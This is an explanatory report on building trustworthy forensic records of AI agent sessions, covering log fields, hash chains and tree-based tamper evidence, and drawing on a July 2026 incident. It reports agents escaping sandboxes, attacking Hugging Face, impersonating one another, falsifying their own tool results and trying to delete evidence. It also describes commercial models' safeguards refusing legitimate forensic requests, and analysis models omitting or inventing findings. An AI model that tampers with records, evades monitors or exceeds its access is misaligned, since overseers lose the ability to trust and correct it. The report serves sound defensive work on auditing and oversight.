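Timing errors can make events appear in the wrong order. If the portal's clock runs two minutes slow, its log will show the administrator's login at 10:05, a minute before the agent's search program opened the credentials file. The agent will then appear to have had nothing to do with the login. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined for METR had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The team estimated those times and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. One falsified result still seemed to predate the agents' message board, which the team now thinks was a mistake, possibly in the timing.

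The record of policy decisions should include the actions that a rule allowed, since an investigator may need to know why a dangerous action got through. Approvals are hard to interpret unless the record also shows what information the reviewer had. A person who approved "access to the portal" may not have known that the agent would use somebody else's account.

The record should never contain the credentials themselves, because anyone who steals the record could then use them. It can store a hash of each credential instead. A plain hash is safe for a long random token but less safe for a password, because a thief can hash millions of common passwords and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the hash calculation prevents this, provided the operator stores the key elsewhere. Credentials in tool results need the same treatment, since an agent that reads a credentials file brings its contents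 into the trace.

### What OpenTelemetry covers

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for the fields in software logs so that different products can read one another's records. It organises these fields into spans, each of which describes one operation and records its start, its end and a link to the operation that caused it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool. OpenTelemetry also defines fields for the system's instructions and for the arguments and ID of each tool call.

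These conventions cover much of the table, but an operator who accepts the defaults may not record the most useful part. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommends recording the model's name and an identifier for each response, and makes the chat history optional. Without that history, the record could show that the model answered at 10:03 and how much text it produced, but not what it had just read. Omitting conversations by default protects privacy, and the operator has to decide before an incident whether that protection is worth the lost evidence.

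Delegation is a larger gap. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out that the conventions record which software ran but not who authorised it or under what constraints. That is enough for a developer looking for a faulty version of an agent, but not for an auditor. Operators can add their own fields for this, and will probably have to add them for credential fingerprints and approvals too.

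The conventions are also still changing. According to Greptime (2026), they were still in "Development" status in May, and an earlier release had renamed the field for the model's provider. OpenTelemetry now marks many of the fields as moved to a separate repository. Operators should store the conventions' version with each trace, because otherwise a search for a new field name may miss older sessions.

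### Why exact replay often fails

Even a record with every field in the table rarely lets investigators reproduce the session. A language model normally chooses each piece of text at random from several likely ones. Turning this randomness off helps, but providers process many customers' requests together, and the way these requests are grouped can affect rounding in the model's calculations. When two options are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change the choice and possibly everything after it. If each of 200 decisions had a 99% chance of coming out the same way, the whole sequence would repeat only about 13% of the time.

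Investigators may not have access to the model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the July intrusion, so METR's team couldn't query it, and OpenAI told the team that its own researchers couldn't either. The agent's environment also changes as websites move and tokens expire. In July, an agent's next step could depend on messages from hundreds of other agents. Repeating an attack on live systems might also repeat the harm.

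Investigators can learn a lot without repeating the session exactly. They can feed the recorded events to a new monitor to see when it would have raised an alarm. They can also give the same model the context it had at 10:05 and let it choose its next step 100 times in an isolated copy of the environment. If it opens the credentials file in 40 of those runs, the behaviour is not rare in that context, although this doesn't establish why it happened in the original session.

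### Detecting changes to a log

A hash function H turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length. In practice, nobody can find two different inputs with the same code. A log can use this to tie every entry to all the earlier ones:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ event i),

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. If someone edits the 10:06 entry to hide the opening of the credentials file, its hash changes, and so does every later hash. An auditor who has kept the final hash will notice the mismatch.

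Someone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recalculate all the later hashes. The operator therefore needs to send the latest hash regularly to a place that neither the agent nor the log's administrators can alter. If the operator does this every minute, an intruder can rewrite about a minute of entries without detection.

Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey found a way to protect the entries in between, which they described in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). The machine that writes the log shares a secret starting key with a trusted computer elsewhere. It uses the current key A(i) to calculate a seal for entry i, a code that nobody can produce without the key. It then calculates the next key,

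A(i+1) = H(A(i)),

and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine at entry 500 finds A(500) and can seal false entries from then on. But nobody can run a hash function backwards to get A(499), so the intruder can't alter earlier entries without the trusted computer detecting it. The machine also encrypts each entry with a key derived from A(i), which keeps the intruder from reading the earlier entries.

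The intruder can still delete entries. An auditor would easily notice entries missing from the middle, but a log that stops early may look as if the machine crashed. The method also depends on the machine erasing its old keys, so a memory copy or backup that contains an old key would weaken the protection.

Hash chains are slow to check. To prove that one event is in the log, the operator may have to supply every event after it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) arranges the hashes in a tree instead. The log hashes each event, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, is left. For four events a, b, c and d, the root is

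H(H(H(a) ‖ H(b)) ‖ H(H(c) ‖ H(d))).

To prove that c is in the log, the operator supplies c, H(d) and the combined hash of a and b. The auditor calculates the root from these and compares it with the root on file.

Doubling the number of events adds only one hash to the proof. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from the July intrusion. Because that number is between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768), proving that any one of them is present takes at most 15 hashes, or 480 bytes with common 32-byte hashes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed about 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

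A tree can also prove that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. This is useful when the organisation that keeps the log is under suspicion, as OpenAI was after July. It works only if someone outside the organisation kept yesterday's root.

### What a valid hash doesn't prove

These methods protect an entry once it is in the log, but they don't prove that the entry was true when written or that every event produced an entry. If a tool reads a password file and reports that it read a table, the log will preserve the false report with a valid hash. If the agent gets another machine to do the work, the log may have no entry for it.

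Digital signatures identify the holder of a key, but they don't make a message true. Agents on the July message board chose their own names, and early on 13 July one of them admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign their messages. By the end of the day, at least 19 had published keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages. Wijk and colleagues found a case in which an agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The signatures also couldn't link a name to a particular session, since an agent could create a key under any name. An operator can avoid this by assigning each session its identity.

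### The falsified transcripts

The agents in the July evaluation tried to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read them. At least 20% of the agents that METR's team examined showed a clear interest in tampering. By the end of 9 July, at least 30 had added false text to the results of their own tool calls. Two days later, agents found ways to replace a result entirely, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran.

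The team found falsified results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it evaluated. All were small tests that were easy to spot, and the team found no case of an agent using the technique to hide a longer series of actions. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. More skilful falsification would also have been harder to find.

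The actions the agents took to prepare the deception appeared in the transcript, and their written reasoning often explained what they were doing. Many also wanted to delete earlier evidence of cheating, but METR's team found no successful attempt. Some agents edited log files on their own machines, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded by a different mechanism.

In its technical report, OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This appears to contradict METR's finding, but both claims can be true if OpenAI means that no agent changed a log after the system had written it. In that case, the transcripts accurately record the false output that the tools returned to the model.

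If OpenAI means that its monitors received accurate results, the claim is harder to accept. METR's team found the false results in transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and guesses that a scorer would have read the same kind. The monitors may have had another record of what really ran, but OpenAI doesn't describe one. Nobody has found a successful deletion or later edit, but some results were false from the start, and it is unclear whether the monitors had accurate copies.

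The claims also cover different material. METR's figure comes from agents that used the main message board between 7 and 13 July, while OpenAI's statement is about the attempts OpenAI observed in a wider review of training and evaluations. Agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems after 13 July, and METR's team can't rule out that some succeeded in changing records after that date.

### Comparing independent records

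The best way to find a false entry is to compare it with a record that the agent couldn't alter. For example, if a transcript shows an agent printing a harmless line of text, that record could show that a different program ran.

| Record | What it might contain | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's transcript | A command to print one line, and the line | Whether that command really ran |
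| Kernel log | A program opened a password file | Why the agent started the program |
| Network log | 40 megabytes went to an unfamiliar address | What encrypted data contained |
| Receiving service's log | An account uploaded a file | Which session used the account |

Any of the last three would give an investigator reason to doubt the transcript. King and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, also found that kernel records and tool logs reveal different attacks. A mismatch shows the investigator where to look, but it isn't proof of falsification, because a tool may retry a request or return a stored copy without contacting the network.

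Two records are independent only if the same intruder can't change both. Some of OpenAI's agents gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes, so they could have altered a kernel log stored there. A log is safer on the computer that hosts the virtual machine, or on a network device outside the virtual machine. Sending each entry elsewhere immediately also limits what an intruder can erase.

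Comparing records can reveal missing ones as well as false ones. On their second visit to OpenAI, METR's investigators had about 285 transcripts. They picked 100 random messages from the message board and tried to find the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, they could trace only three to a transcript in their collection, and OpenAI later traced six. The investigators concluded that most of the relevant activity was missing.

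OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and identified the likely author of six more. This is good evidence that few of the board's authors were missing, although some transcripts still had gaps. The team estimates that container resets, which returned an agent to an earlier state, had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity. Checking the transcripts for valid hashes would not have revealed either problem.

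### How Hugging Face rebuilt the intrusion

Hugging Face had to investigate without OpenAI's transcripts. While stopping the intrusion, its staff recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside machine the agents had used as a base. According to the company's account in Schneier, the staff linked these logs to shell commands and then compared them with records from Hugging Face's own servers.

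Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions (17,613 according to the replay page of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*) from the period between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The few actions that mattered were hidden among thousands that led nowhere. The agents had also split up and encrypted much of the material they sent. Hugging Face calls reconstructing all this by hand "impractical" in a passage quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

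Hugging Face used language model agents to read the full action log, build a timeline and list the credentials the intruders had touched. The agents also separated real damage from activity meant to distract defenders. Hugging Face says this took hours, while such work usually takes days.

Hugging Face first tried to investigate the intrusion with leading models through their providers' commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Staff had to submit real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Punto Informatico's *Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July,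 describes the investigation with this model.

METR's team had a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI gave the team access without the cyber safeguards. Other providers could offer verified investigators the same access. That would prevent refusals, but investigators would still have to send stolen credentials and details of their systems to another company. Hugging Face therefore recommends choosing a model that can run in-house and testing it before an incident occurs, though it says it isn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

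Hugging Face's reconstruction relies on the records it could recover, which begin on 9 July, the day after OpenAI's agents had returned to the internet, and don't contain the agents' full reasoning. This probably explains why Hugging Face disagreed with METR's investigators, who could read the reasoning, about what the agents were trying to do. Logs of actions are much better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it.

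### Checking a language model's analysis

Investigators who use language models to read logs need to check the models' work. In METR's inquiry, one analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The models' accounts could also be too lenient. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, the model that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second model's review suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

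METR's investigators also relied on one of the models under investigation. They saw no sign that it lied to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed. Hugging Face avoided this conflict by using a model from another developer, but it hasn't published an error rate for its analysis, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the analysis was.

Every statement in a model's report should cite the log entries that support it, so that a person can look them up. Ordinary software should do the counting. Investigators can add a few invented events to a copy of the log and check how many the model finds. This tests for omissions, which are hard to detect by rereading the report.

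Random checks help estimate the overall error rate. If a reviewer examined 300 of Hugging Face's 6,280 clusters, chosen at random, and found no mistakes, the true error rate would probably be below 1%. About 60 clusters could still contain errors, and one of them might record the theft of an important credential. A person should therefore check every finding about stolen credentials, copied data or access to a new system, as well as a random sample of the rest.

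Separate investigations can also correct one another. Hugging Face's first disclosure described both weaknesses the agents used to get in as ways to run code. Its later timeline describes one of them as a way to read files, as does OpenAI's report, which draws on evidence from the agents' side.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act will require logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation using the system. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period.

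None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Even then, the articles will leave operators to decide much of what the record contains and how to make it trustworthy. Most coding agents aren't high-risk systems under the Act, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so it would probably not have required logs of OpenAI's July evaluation. Article 12 lists the fields to record only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features, and it doesn't require hash chains or other ways to detect tampering.

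### Retention, access and custody

A detailed record of an agent's work can contain customers' messages, employees' mistakes and descriptions of a company's defences. Investigators want to keep everything because nobody knows in advance which detail will matter. That conflicts with EU data protection law, which requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it.

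An operator can reduce the conflict by keeping different parts of the record for different periods. For example, it might keep times, session numbers, policy decisions and credential fingerprints for a year but delete message text after a month, unless an alert has linked the session to an incident. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it normally has to suspend routine deletion of relevant records.

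Deleting an entry ordinarily breaks a hash chain. If the log encrypts each session's entries with a separate key and hashes the encrypted text, the operator can destroy the key instead, which makes the entries unreadable while the hashes still match. Crosby and Wallach's design instead lets a log delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others.

The agent's machine should be able to add entries to the log but not read, change or delete them. An agent that can read the log may learn what the monitor has noticed. People who investigate incidents need more access, but few need the whole log. A reviewer can often settle a false alarm from the list of tool calls, without opening the conversation. The system should record every time someone opens or copies the log, and the people it records shouldn't be able to edit those entries.

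If the record may become evidence in a dispute, the operator also needs a chain of custody, which is a written history of who has held it. For each copy, this history lists the source, the time it was made, who made it, its hash and every later handover. Investigators work on a duplicate and leave the original untouched. The hash shows that a copy hasn't changed since collection, but not whether the record was changed before then.

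METR's copy of the message board illustrates that limit. OpenAI collected it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran Artifactory. METR's team found attempts to edit or delete messages, but found none that succeeded. It considers a significant change unlikely but has not ruled one out. If OpenAI had stored an hourly hash of Artifactory's contents on a separate system, the investigators could have checked whether the messages from the attack had changed since 13 July.
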